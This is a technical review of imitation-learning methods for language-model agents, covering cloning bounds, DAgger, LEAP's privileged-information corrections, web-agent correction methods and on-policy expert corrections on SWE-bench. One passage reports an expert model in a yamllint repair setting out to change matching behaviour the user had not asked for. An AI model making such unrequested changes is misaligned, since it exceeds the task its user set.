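The experiments support the theorem on tasks that meet its assumptions. Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts on tasks of 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure walks, and in the Atari game BeamRider. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the student's shortfall relative to the expert barely changed with task length in Walker2d and shrank slightly with length in BeamRider. However, the student had the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that it can represent the expert's policy (realizability), and a longer walk requires no new skill.

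They also trained small language models to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and in this task the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, and therefore a larger $\Pi$. A measure of the size of the expert's weights did rise with length. Software repair is probably more like the bracket task than the walk, because a 200-turn repair rarely just repeats the kind of work in a 20-turn one.

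### Shared weights and limited students

The theorem supports demonstrations most strongly when a single set of weights chooses the action at every turn, as in a transformer language model. With a separate policy for each turn, as in forward training, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee for cloning becomes quadratic in $T$ again when the loss at each turn can be as high as 1. DAgger then has the better guarantee, because its bound replaces $R$ with $u$.

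Realizability is much harder to defend. An 8B student may be unable to reproduce a frontier model with any setting of its weights, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error. If even the best available student disagrees with the expert on a share $\varepsilon$ of turns, Foster and colleagues' own bound for cloning that minimizes the number of mismatches contains the term $RT\varepsilon$, which allows errors to compound again.

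Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that log loss has the same problem. They construct cases in which the best available student is at squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but training with log loss produces one at a distance on the order of $T\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ counts tokens in text generation. The same paper gives an estimator that avoids the factor $T$ using demonstrations alone, so limited students don't need interaction to avoid it. The demonstrations contain enough information, but the estimator compares every pair of candidate policies on whole trajectories, which takes too much computation for a large network. The paper also proves that the factor $T$ is unavoidable for a broad family of methods that learn one step at a time, including forward training, which is interactive.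 The proof uses a student that is only very slightly limited, so it may not describe the large mismatches found in practice.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, measure the mismatch between student and expert by reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student for doing things the expert is unlikely to do but not for leaving out some of the things the expert does. That seems a fair standard for a small model. They show that training on expert-generated trajectories can achieve the best possible rate even by this standard, and that DAgger-style training can fail.

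Their counterexample has two turns and two policies. The bad policy often visits a state that the good policy almost never reaches but would handle badly. If training starts with the bad policy, all the labels come from the states it visits. The good policy looks worse on those states, so the student never switches to it. Liu and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to states that a candidate policy would rarely reach. For a coding agent, labels from a weak early student's states could therefore be harmful as well as wasted.

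Misspecification therefore favours interaction only if the student can fit the corrections and mistakes are repairable, which are DAgger's two usual conditions. Foster and colleagues give a two-turn example that meets both. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes a great many demonstrations to learn, while the right response at the second turn is simple. Cloning has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can ignore it and learn to recover at the second turn, so the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the pattern is. A code repair has something of this structure if it matters little which file the agent opens first, as long as the agent knows what to do next.

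### Random, noisy and better-informed experts

Language-model experts are random because they sample their output. With a random expert, cloning's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and on tasks where every turn can add a loss of 1, the number of demonstrations needed is again quadratic in $T$ in the worst case. Foster and colleagues' lower bound for random experts also applies to interactive methods, so randomness alone gives neither approach an advantage.

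The case for demonstrations alone is weaker if some of the expert's randomness consists of mistakes that the student should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse an expert that takes the right action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution. (Block co-wrote both this paper and the original one.) To match the clean expert, any method that learns only from demonstrations needs, in the worst case, a number of demonstrations that grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. For 50 turns, this factor is about 14 at 5% noise and about 110,000 at 20%. With interaction, the requirement grows only polynomially with $T$.

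If an expert slips on 20% of turns, only about one 50-turn demonstration in 70,000 contains no slip. If a slip leads to states that an expert without noise would never visit, the later part of the correct path hardly appears in the data. An interactive student can stay on the correct path and collect several expert labels at each state. Because the noise varies between labels, the student can compare them to identify the right action.

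Sriraman and colleagues tested this on the addition of 31 numbers modulo 7. With a noise-free expert, cloning learned fastest, as the original theorem suggests. With 20% noise, their interactive method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning learned nothing even after more than a million expert interactions. Two standard forms of on-policy distillation also failed, so interaction alone wasn't enough. In the successful method, the student took its most probable action instead of sampling.

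On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 270-million-parameter student learned from a 1-billion-parameter expert. All the interactive methods did substantially better than cloning, even without added noise. This counts against the view that demonstrations suffice, though the student may well be too small to represent the expert.

Real experts' mistakes are less random than this noise. A model that misreads a bug report will often misread it the same way each time, so asking again won't reveal the error. The separation also depends on the goal. If it is enough to match the expert, mistakes included, the original guarantee for cloning still applies.

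An expert with privileged information creates another kind of mismatch. If it has seen the correct patch, it opens the right file at once, and a student trained on its demonstrations learns to act as if it knew where the fault was. The demonstrations never show what to do after a wrong guess. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a study of planning problems with uncertain outcomes, compared several experts and found that DAgger-style interaction helped most when the expert knew the outcomes in advance. It helped less with the other experts because their demonstrations already covered most of the states the student would meet. Interaction is therefore more useful when the expert has privileged information, as long as the student could justify the expert's labelled actions from what it has seen. The corrections in LEAP, a method for language-model agents,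 depend on this condition.

### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Foster and colleagues count attempts at the task. In DAgger the expert labels every turn of an attempt, so an attempt costs about the same number of labels with either method. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the student makes a complete attempt, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the student updates before trying again. For a deterministic expert that the student can represent, the shortfall after $N$ labels is at most about

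$$uT\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}$$

This does not contradict the lower bound. STAGGER uses $N$ attempts to collect $N$ labels, while $N$ demonstrations contain $NT$ expert actions. STAGGER therefore saves labels, but the analysis does not count the student's extra attempts.

Suppose that an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as one expert action in a demonstration. The price of $N$ labels then buys $CN/T$ demonstrations, for which cloning's guarantee is about $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. Comparing the two, interaction has the better guarantee if

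$$C < \frac{R}{u}$$

In a 50-turn task where each turn can add a loss of 1 and a mistake sets the agent back three turns, interaction is better as long as a label costs less than about 17 demonstrated actions. In a pass-or-fail task where one wrong turn lowers the chance of success by at most 5 percentage points, the limit is 20 demonstrated actions. If a single turn can ruin the attempt, as a wrong purchase does in WebShop, $R/u$ is 1 and interaction has no advantage at any realistic label cost. These thresholds come from comparing upper bounds without their constant factors, so they can't settle which method is better when the label cost is close to the limit.

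With a language model as the expert, $C$ can be high. Again assuming 1,000 tokens per turn, labelling one random state in a 50-turn attempt means reading about 24,500 tokens of unfamiliar history on average, while an expert giving a demonstration can cache its earlier turns and read only the newest 1,000 tokens. If reading were the only expense, $C$ would be about 25, above the threshold of 17 in the first example. Writing costs more per token than reading, which lowers the ratio. Labelling several turns of the same attempt would also spread the cost of reading over more labels, but waiting for a whole trajectory of labels before each update can weaken Li and Zhang's guarantee by a factor of $T$.

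Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several tasks, it matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. They also tested WARM-STAGGER, which trains on demonstrations first and then queries the expert for labels.

Li and Zhang motivate combining demonstrations with interactive labels through a driving task beside a cliff, with a safe slope next to it and a rest area where an agent can get stuck. Demonstrations teach the student to drive along the edge but not to leave the rest area, because the expert never ends up there. A student that starts untrained and learns only from interactive labels keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn anything else. With enough demonstrations to cover the edge, the student needs only a few labels in the rest area to complete its training. Li and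 Zhang prove that the combination can require far less expert effort than either source alone. On the movement tasks, the combination also did best when an interactive label counted as twice the effort of a demonstrated action, given a suitable share of demonstrations.

### What each side predicts for agents

If demonstrations are enough, a student as capable as its expert should trail the expert by no more on long pass-or-fail tasks than on short ones, given the same number of demonstrations. Testing this requires tasks that get longer without getting harder, such as making the same kind of repair in more files. Ordinary benchmarks can't isolate the effect of length because their longer tasks usually require more skill too.

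Varying the student's size would help distinguish between possible reasons why corrections help. If they help because small students can't represent the expert, the benefit should shrink as the student approaches the expert's size. If they help because the expert makes random mistakes, they should still help when the two models are the same size.

Li and Zhang's condition predicts that, for the same amount of expert work, corrections should do best on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, such as misplacing an object in ALFWorld, and worst where mistakes are final. Their hybrid result also suggests that starting with demonstrations and then adding a modest number of corrections should work better than devoting all the expert's work to either one. A fair test has to count everything the expert reads and writes, and preferably the student's own attempts too.

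The theories disagree more about how often to revisit the student's states than about whether to visit them. DAgger collects new labels after every update, whereas Liu and colleagues' counterexample shows that a student's states can be misleading. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested 17 student-expert pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, using attempts sampled once from the untrained student and reused throughout training. This often worked better than sampling new attempts as the student changed, especially for poorly matched pairs, whose later attempts could become unlike anything the expert would write. The experts in these tests scored tokens instead of supplying whole turns, so the result may not apply to corrections. If it does, a single round of labels would be enough for many agents, and interaction would require far fewer resources.

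## LEAP: corrections from an expert with hidden information

DAgger needs an expert that can give good answers in any state the student reaches, which can be harder than doing the task. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but has put the wrong object in the microwave. The expert must notice the mistake and empty the microwave before continuing. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, add that correcting is even harder when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, since an expert that doesn't know where the mug is can only guess where the student should look. GPT-4o, the expert in most of their experiments, solved only 65.7% of their ALFWorld test games when it played them itself.

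LEAP (Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege) gives the expert privileged information, such as the locations of important objects in a game. The expert uses this information to choose a better action, then justifies the choice with reasons that the student could have worked out from what it has seen.

### From a failed attempt to a correction

The loop starts with behaviour cloning. For ALFWorld, Choudhury and Sodhi took recorded demonstrations of the 3,257 training games, had GPT-4o write a reason for each action, and fine-tuned the student, Llama 3 8B, on the result. The student then plays training games. When it fails one, GPT-4o receives the complete record of the attempt and a privileged description of the game, which lists the objects needed, their locations and a short sequence of actions that would solve it. GPT-4o summarises the student's mistakes and writes a better reason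 and action for each turn, picking the action from the commands the game allowed at that point. The student trains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the next round begins.

WebShop works the same way, except that the privileged description gives the required attributes, option and price limit, and names a product that meets them. Another difference is that the expert corrects only the turns that are clearly wrong. In InterCode Bash, where the agent handles files by typing commands, the privileged information is a correct command.

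Like DAgger, LEAP does not execute the corrected actions, so their outcomes can't be checked. The privileged information partly makes up for this, because an expert that knows where the mug is is unlikely to send the student to the wrong place.

For a 50-turn attempt with 1,000 tokens per turn, correcting the whole attempt in one response also reduces the expert's reading from 1.2 million tokens to about 50,000. The expert still has to write a great deal, which Choudhury and Sodhi count among LEAP's limitations. Only failed attempts go to the expert, so it should have fewer to correct as the student improves. If the student failed as often on the training games as on similar test games, one pass through all the training games would give the expert about 1,020 attempts to correct in the first round and about 120 in the second.

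In one training game, the student has to find two cellphones. It has looked in drawer 1 and plans to check the other drawers in order. GPT-4o's privileged description places one of the phones at desk 1, so GPT-4o corrects the action to going there. Its stated reason is that people often leave phones on desks, so opening every drawer in turn would be inefficient. The student could have generated that reason without being given the phone's location.

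In one test game, the agent must put a watch in a safe. The cloned student checks the side table and then goes from shelf to shelf, up to shelf 12, without finding the watch. After one round of corrections, the student checks the side table, reasons that a dresser often holds valuables, finds the watch there and puts it in the safe.

Besides common sense, the corrections probably teach the student where ALFWorld tends to put objects. The privileged descriptions reflect the actual locations, so although the student can't predict the right place in any single game, it can learn over many corrected games which places are most likely. GPT-4o's guesses about locations, by contrast, come from internet text. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute most of the student's lead over GPT-4o to more efficient searching.

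### Results on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Student | Demonstrations only | Best result with corrections | GPT-4o without privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, 500 tasks | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 points | 61.8 points | 58.4 points |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

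All of these models date from 2024. Corrections helped in every case, and they cut the ALFWorld student's average number of actions per game from 18.6 to 11.3. BUTLER, a 2020 agent built on the much smaller language model BERT, had already learned ALFWorld through DAgger, which also labels the student's own states, and scored 35.0%.

Nearly all of the improvement on ALFWorld came in the first round, which raised the student's score to 91.0%. The second round lowered it to 83.6%, mostly because of failures in two of the six task types, and the third raised it to 91.8%. The test set has 134 games, so the first and third scores differ by only one game. Chance may explain some of the ten-game drop in the second round, but the score also fell from 96.4% to 90.0% on a second set of about 140 games more similar to the training games. More corrections can therefore make a student worse, which is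 a good reason to use validation tasks to choose among the rounds, as DAgger does.

WebShop gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, so its scores are not success rates. An agent that never buys anything gets no points. The cloned student often kept turning pages after finding a suitable product, and in some corrections the expert told it to stop browsing and buy. In others, the expert sent it back to the search page because the product was the wrong size. The score rose to 51.8 after one round and 61.8 after two.

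The GPT-4o that the students outperform in the table plays without the privileged information, so it is a weaker agent than the expert that corrected them, although Choudhury and Sodhi describe the students as surpassing their teacher. When GPT-4o had that information and demonstrated ALFWorld games for another experiment, it always succeeded.

### What the student could have known

An expert that acts on hidden information breaks the realizability assumption behind the case for behaviour cloning, however large the student is, because no policy that sees only the history can match it. LEAP's theory measures the size of this mismatch. Let $h_t$ be the history that the student sees at turn $t$ and $z_t$ the privileged information. The realizability gap is

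$$\epsilon = \sup_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,z_t)\sim d_t^{\pi}}\big\|\pi_e(\cdot\mid z_t)-\pi^\star(\cdot\mid h_t)\big\|_1$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy the student could learn, and the supremum picks the policy $\pi$ whose states make the mismatch largest. The distance adds up the differences in probability over all actions, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

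Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten closed cabinets. An informed expert goes straight to the right one. The student gives the right cabinet a probability of 1/10 on average, however it spreads its guesses, so the average distance at this turn is 1.8 and training cannot reduce it.

Choudhury and Sodhi prove that at least one of the students from $N$ rounds satisfies the following bound, written here for losses instead of the rewards they use:

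$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)}{T} \;\le\; \frac{J(\pi_e)}{T} + u\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N)$$

As in DAgger's analysis, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can raise $J$, and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. Privileged information makes the expert better, which lowers $J(\pi_e)$, but it also widens the gap $\epsilon$. If most turns were like the one with the ten cabinets, the bound would not rule out the student failing completely.

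The best expert for teaching is therefore one that holds back. Choudhury and Sodhi define a constrained expert $\pi_\delta$, which comes as close as it can to the fully informed expert while staying within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from what the same model would do without the privileged information. For this expert, $\epsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)}{T} \;\le\; \frac{J(\pi_\delta)}{T} + u_\delta\big(\sqrt{2\delta}+\gamma_N\big)$$

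where $u_\delta$ is the cost of a wrong action measured against the constrained expert. At $\delta=0$ the expert ignores what it has been shown, and at very large values it ignores what the student can see, so the best setting should lie in between. The proof assumes that the student can represent the uninformed expert. This is doubtful for an 8B student of GPT-4o, and reducing $\delta$ doesn't remove the error that comes from the student's limited size.

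One way to approximate the constrained expert is to sample several corrections and favour those to which the model would also assign high probability without the privileged information. Choudhury and Sodhi had no access to these probabilities for GPT-4o, so they instead instructed it in the prompt to use the information without revealing it.

### Five levels of disclosure

To test the trade-off, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the prompt, ranging from no use of privileged information to unrestricted use, and trained a student for one round with each. Before that round, the student had solved 88 of the 134 ALFWorld games. Afterward, it solved 98 (73.1%) with no privileged information, 122 (91.0%) with the middle version, which is the standard LEAP prompt, and 7 (5.2%) with unrestricted use.

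For example, in one game the student must put two kettles in a cabinet. The uninformed expert suggests a cabinet, which is sensible but wrong. The middle expert sends the student to stove burner 4 because kettles are more likely to be on a burner than in a drawer. The unrestricted expert also sends it to burner 4, but explains that the kettle is there.

Both informed experts chose the same action here, so the harm probably comes largely from the reasoning. A student trained on the unrestricted expert's reasons learns to state the location of an object it hasn't seen, so in a new game it will make up a location and act on it. Even the middle expert's correction isn't fully realizable, because nothing in the history favours burner 4 over burner 1, but its reason remains true in other games.

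Later work suggests that the kind of privileged information matters, as well as how openly the expert uses it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, concludes that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the answer. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites controlled comparisons in which showing the teacher a correct reference answer did not consistently help the student. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) uses a much weaker hint to train agents that operate phones. The teacher is the same model as the student, except that it also sees the next screen from a successful demonstration.

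Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, control the gap through training instead of prompting. Their model plays both roles, one with hints from a stronger agent's successful attempts and one without. The hints may be the stronger agent's full tool calls, only the tool names, or a summary written by the model itself. The version with hints is rewarded for success and penalized for moving away from what the version without hints would do, much as $\delta$ limits LEAP's constrained expert. Penaloza and colleagues also found that models below the frontier often have to learn to use such hints before benefiting from them.

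### Where the gain comes from

The test with five prompts roughly separates two sources of LEAP's first-round gain on ALFWorld. Corrections from an uninformed GPT-4o added 10 solved games, and the privileged information added another 24. The privileged information would not necessarily add 24 games without the corrections. In a separate experiment, Choudhury and Sodhi gave GPT-4o the same information and the same instruction not to reveal it, but had it demonstrate the games from the start. A student trained on those demonstrations solved only 42.5% of the test games, compared with 65.7% for the student trained on the original demonstrations.

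When that student succeeded, it took 8.4 actions on average, compared with 12.7 for the student trained on the original demonstrations and 10.1 for the corrected student. GPT-4o had gone more or less directly to each object, so its demonstrations contained no failed searches for the student to learn from. After a wrong guess, the student could invent objects or keep returning to the same place. Using privileged information in demonstrations lowered the score by 23 points, while using it in corrections raised the score by 18.

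The corrected student had also trained on the original demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy labels. Comparing the corrected student with one trained on those demonstrations plus an equal number of informed ones would measure more precisely the gain from labelling the student's own states. Still, the 65-game gap between the corrected student and the one with informed demonstrations is too large to put down to chance, and the failures are those expected from covariate shift.

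The expert can be weaker when the privileged information leaves it less to work out. Choudhury and Sodhi replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3 8B, the same model as the student, and gave it the privileged descriptions. On ALFWorld, the student rose from 65.7% to 82.1% in one round and 91.8% in two, matching the best result with GPT-4o at a small fraction of the price. On WebShop, the student reached only 39.8 points after two rounds, a gain about a third as large as the one from GPT-4o's corrections. In ALFWorld, knowing where an object is nearly determines the next action, whereas a shopping agent still has to judge which search or product page is worth pursuing.

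### Fine-tuning or preference optimisation

Each correction comes with the turn that the student originally wrote, so the two can also serve as a preference pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs. With $y^+$ for the expert's version, $y^-$ for the student's and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the student before the update, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right)$$

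where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the student may move from its starting point. After one round on ALFWorld, supervised fine-tuning reached 91.0%, while DPO reached 71.6% with one value of $\beta$ and 70.9% with another.

One possible reason is that the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the student's old turn and the expert's turn change relative to each other. Making the student's turn ten times less likely reduces the loss exactly as much as making the expert's turn ten times more likely. A student may therefore learn not to open drawer 2, but then open drawer 3 instead of going to the desk as the expert did. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of going to the desk, which lowers the probability of all other actions combined.

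Choudhury and Sodhi give a similar explanation, that fine-tuning treats the correction as better than any alternative. They tested this with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single examples labelled as good or bad. With the weight of the bad examples set to zero, KTO behaves much like fine-tuning, and it reached 88.1%. They trained DPO with a learning rate 60 times lower than fine-tuning's, which might have held it back, but KTO used the same low rate. The evidence favours fine-tuning for corrections of this kind, though it comes from a single round with one student on one benchmark.

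### Harder websites

WebArena and its successors have agents do tasks on working copies of websites that are more complicated than WebShop. In *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026), an expert corrects a student on two of these benchmarks, WebArena-Infinity, which has 1,620 tasks, and WebArena-Lite. According to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks selected from WebArena's original 812.

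In the rollback method (SRC), the student acts for up to three turns, and the expert reviews them. If the expert finds a harmful turn, the program resets the website, replays the good turns before it, and has the expert supply one action before the student continues. A student trained on expert demonstrations solved 25.3% of WebArena-Infinity, and adding the SRC data raised this to 35.0%. Only 14.2% of the SRC training examples were expert actions, and the rest were the student's own turns that the expert had accepted.

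Almost all of the improvement was on the medium and hard tasks. Success rose from 66.9% to 67.3% on easy tasks, from 42.3% to 56.2% on medium ones and from 11.5% to 22.3% on hard ones. The harder tasks also take more steps. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged about 5 steps in its successful attempts at easy tasks, 9 at medium ones and 14 at hard ones. These results are consistent with the corrections reducing compounding error, although the hard tasks probably also demand more skill.

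The same experiments include a version of LEAP, which scored 31.8% on WebArena-Infinity and 26.8% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 25.3% and 20.5% for demonstrations alone. The LEAP scores may include the expert's help, because the results list expert queries beside them, as they do for runs in which the expert was helping, and list none for students that acted alone. The ranking on WebArena-Lite is uncertain either way, because the SRC student scored 24.0% and the standard error with 165 tasks is over three points.

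The comparison of expert queries is no more reliable. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* reports 27.4 expert queries per WebArena-Infinity task for the LEAP version and 12.0 for SRC, but its appendix gives 27.7 queries per completed task for SRC, which would remove the advantage. The LEAP version also makes about one query per turn, whereas the original method corrects a whole attempt in one response. A comparison within SRC is more informative. On tasks from three of the websites, reviewing every turn took 3,324 queries and gave 45.6% success during data collection, while reviewing every seven turns took 1,831 queries and gave 50.6%.

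In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) use GPT-5.5 as the expert and give it no privileged description of the task. It reads a failed attempt, finds the turn where the student went wrong, and rewrites the reasoning, plan, notes and action of every turn from there on. It writes each correction from the same page and history the student saw. Ishmam and Marino tested the method, WebKD, on their earlier benchmark *TimeWarp* (2026), which presents the same tasks on websites designed in the styles of different eras.

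A 4B Qwen 3.5 student trained on GPT-5.5's successful demonstrations solved 29.8% of the tasks. Corrections in GPT-5.5's own style brought it to 33.0%. When GPT-5.5 also saw samples of the student's writing and imitated them, the student reached 41.1%. Each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the 3.2-point gain from corrections in GPT-5.5's own style could be chance, but the benefit of matching the student's style is better supported.

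The tokens that the student found least likely dominate the cross-entropy loss, and these were mostly in the wording of GPT-5.5's reasoning. The action that fixes the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the loss, so the student trained mainly on how GPT-5.5 writes. Ishmam and Marino also give more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the corrected action more likely, and penalise the student for changing its way of reasoning too much. The score was still 36.3% with ordinary cross-entropy and no penalty, so these changes matter less than the style of the corrections.

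WebKD was also the best method for two other small students, with 34.6% for a 9B model and 39.8% for Gemma 4 E4B. Much of its benefit came from students checking their work more carefully and getting out of loops, habits that error-free demonstrations don't teach. The 4B student's score also depended on the expert. It reached 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the editor but only 26.9% with the 27B version of Qwen 3.8, which is lower than with demonstrations alone.

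Self-correction failed here, with a 4B student dropping to 23.6% after editing its own failures. Llama 3 8B had improved greatly by correcting itself in ALFWorld, most likely because it could use privileged information to see where it had gone wrong. Websites that weren't built for training don't provide this information, so corrections there depend on an expert that can find the mistake without it. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, the students scored below 8% with every method. WebKD roughly doubled the best competing score for the 9B student, but most of the gain was on easy tasks, which have few steps over which errors can compound.

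## On-policy expert corrections: the expert finishes the student's attempt

LEAP doesn't test its corrections, but in software repair, unit tests can check the expert's work if the expert completes the attempt itself. Lauffer and colleagues published a method that does this in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The student begins a repair, and a stronger model, the expert, takes every turn from the state the student reached to the end of the task. They call this continuation an on-policy expert correction.

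### From handover to training example

The method turns an attempt into training data in five steps.

1. Draw a whole number $\kappa$ at random between 0 and 30, and let the student take the first $\kappa$ turns.
2. Rewrite the history in the expert's format, including the instructions, the problem statement and the tool calls, and let the expert continue to the end.
3. Run the unit tests and discard the attempt if any of them fails. Discard it too if the student finished before the handover, since it then contains no expert turns.
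4. Discard attempts with long repetitive stretches.
5. Convert the rest to the student's format and train on the expert's turns.

For a passing attempt of $T$ turns, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{T}\ell(\theta;s_t,a_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the same cross-entropy as in behaviour cloning. The student's $\kappa$ turns remain in every state $s_t$, but the training code masks them, as it does the environment's replies. At $\kappa=0$ the attempt is an ordinary demonstration.

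The 32B student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together attempted 2,308 tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of repair problems for training. They solved 62.3% of them, or about 1,440, but this pass produced only 961 corrections. In most of the other solved attempts, the student presumably finished before the handover. This also makes early handovers more common, because an attempt has to last at least 16 turns to have a handover at turn 16. Lauffer and colleagues split their corrections into three groups of roughly equal size, with handovers at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30.

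### The second half of the yamllint repair

In the yamllint repair, the expert took over after 29 turns, close to the latest possible point. The student had just displayed lines 100 to 150 of `config.py`. The expert's first two commands displayed lines 150 to 200 and 200 to 238, exactly as the student had done on its previous pass through the file. The expert didn't depart from this pattern until its third turn, when it named two places where the code rejects a list and wrote a short script to reproduce the user's problem.

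The script fails with the message that `ignore` should contain file patterns, which confirms the diagnosis. The expert edits both places, and yamllint then accepts lists. Yamllint still doesn't ignore one file that it should, and the expert traces this to its own script, which had passed the file's full temporary path. This is useful for a student that tends to keep reading, because it shows how to form a hypothesis and test it.

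The rest of the continuation is a worse example. Patterns attached to a single rule still don't work in the expert's script. The expert first attributes the failure to a method that doesn't handle lists, then concludes that the program never converts the lists, and then finds that it does. It eventually sets out to change the matching method so that patterns without the `.yaml` ending also match files with it, which the user had not asked for. After about thirty expert turns, the project's tests pass, and the whole continuation, including the wrong diagnoses, becomes training data.

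### Gains and losses against DAgger

The main gain over DAgger is the outcome check, because the expert carries out its own decisions and the tests then evaluate the result. Lauffer's blog post on the work, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adds the practical advantage that the expert processes the student's history once, at the handover, and can cache it for the remaining turns. The method also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

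However, it isn't clear that the check improves the student. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compared training on all complete continuations with training only on the successful ones. Filtering lowered accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on HotpotQA and raised it by 1.21 on ALFWorld, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. These experiments used other tasks and smaller students, so the check may matter more in software repair. The check also doesn't reduce the cost of using the expert, since a rejected continuation costs as much as an accepted one of the same length.

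On-policy expert corrections lose DAgger's theoretical guarantee, which requires expert labels throughout the student's own attempts. In each correction, only the expert's first action follows a history written by the student alone. Later actions follow a history that also includes the expert's actions, and by the expert's thirtieth turn, that history may include a nearly finished repair that the student would not have reached. The student's turns stay in the context, however, so the student still learns to act after a messy start.

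Lauffer and colleagues collect corrections from a fixed student and then train on them, so the recorded turns become less typical of the student as training proceeds. They suggest several rounds of collection as a remedy and acknowledge that their method has no known no-regret guarantee. The dataset also contains no advice for states where the student has damaged the code so badly that the expert can't repair it, because the test filter removes failed attempts.

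This may be a small loss, since the original guarantee doesn't cover neural networks anyway. The practical question is whether a few hundred corrections help more than the same number of demonstrations.

### Measuring the drift

The method assumes that students end up in states the expert's demonstrations don't cover. To test this, Lauffer and colleagues selected ten SWE-smith problems at random and collected 50 rollouts from each model. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were a 7B and a 32B model trained to imitate its demonstrations. All the models sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation small.

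A text-embedding model, the 8B Qwen3 embedder, turned the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that histories with similar content lie close together. At each turn, the researchers formed groups of ten histories and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each group. They then computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups, which has the standard form

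$$d^2=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average position of a group and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. The distance is zero if the two Gaussians coincide. It grows as their centres move apart or their spreads differ.

The distance dips slightly until about turn 10, rises sharply until turn 30, and then keeps rising more slowly. The KL divergence follows a similar trend. The researchers also compared groups of expert rollouts with one another, and that distance stayed close to zero. So the rise is unlikely to come from attempts naturally spreading out over time or from the small groups, even though ten points are very few for estimating a spread in 4,096 dimensions.

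This is good evidence that cloned students drift from the expert, but not that drift makes them fail. Lauffer notes that the 7B and 32B students drift by very similar amounts. Yet the 32B model solves 36.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' own evaluation, while the 7B model's published score is 15.2%. If distance from the expert determined success, these scores should be much closer.

Drift can also be harmless, since a student that repairs the fault in another valid way moves away from the expert too. Failure can cause drift instead of resulting from it. A student that cannot find the fault will keep opening files, and its history will look less and less like that of an expert who has moved on to editing. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem and turn would help separate these explanations. The students in this measurement had trained only on demonstrations,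 so measuring the distance again after training on corrections would show whether corrections reduce it.

### Results for the 32B student

A more direct test is to change the training data and count the repairs. The 32B student is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after training on 2,000 public demonstrations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 3,000 demonstrations from the same set were available for comparison. Every row of the table starts from this student, and all scores are for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

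| Additional training data | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 31.2% |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 172 | 34.4% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 180 | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 195 | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 200 | 40.0% |

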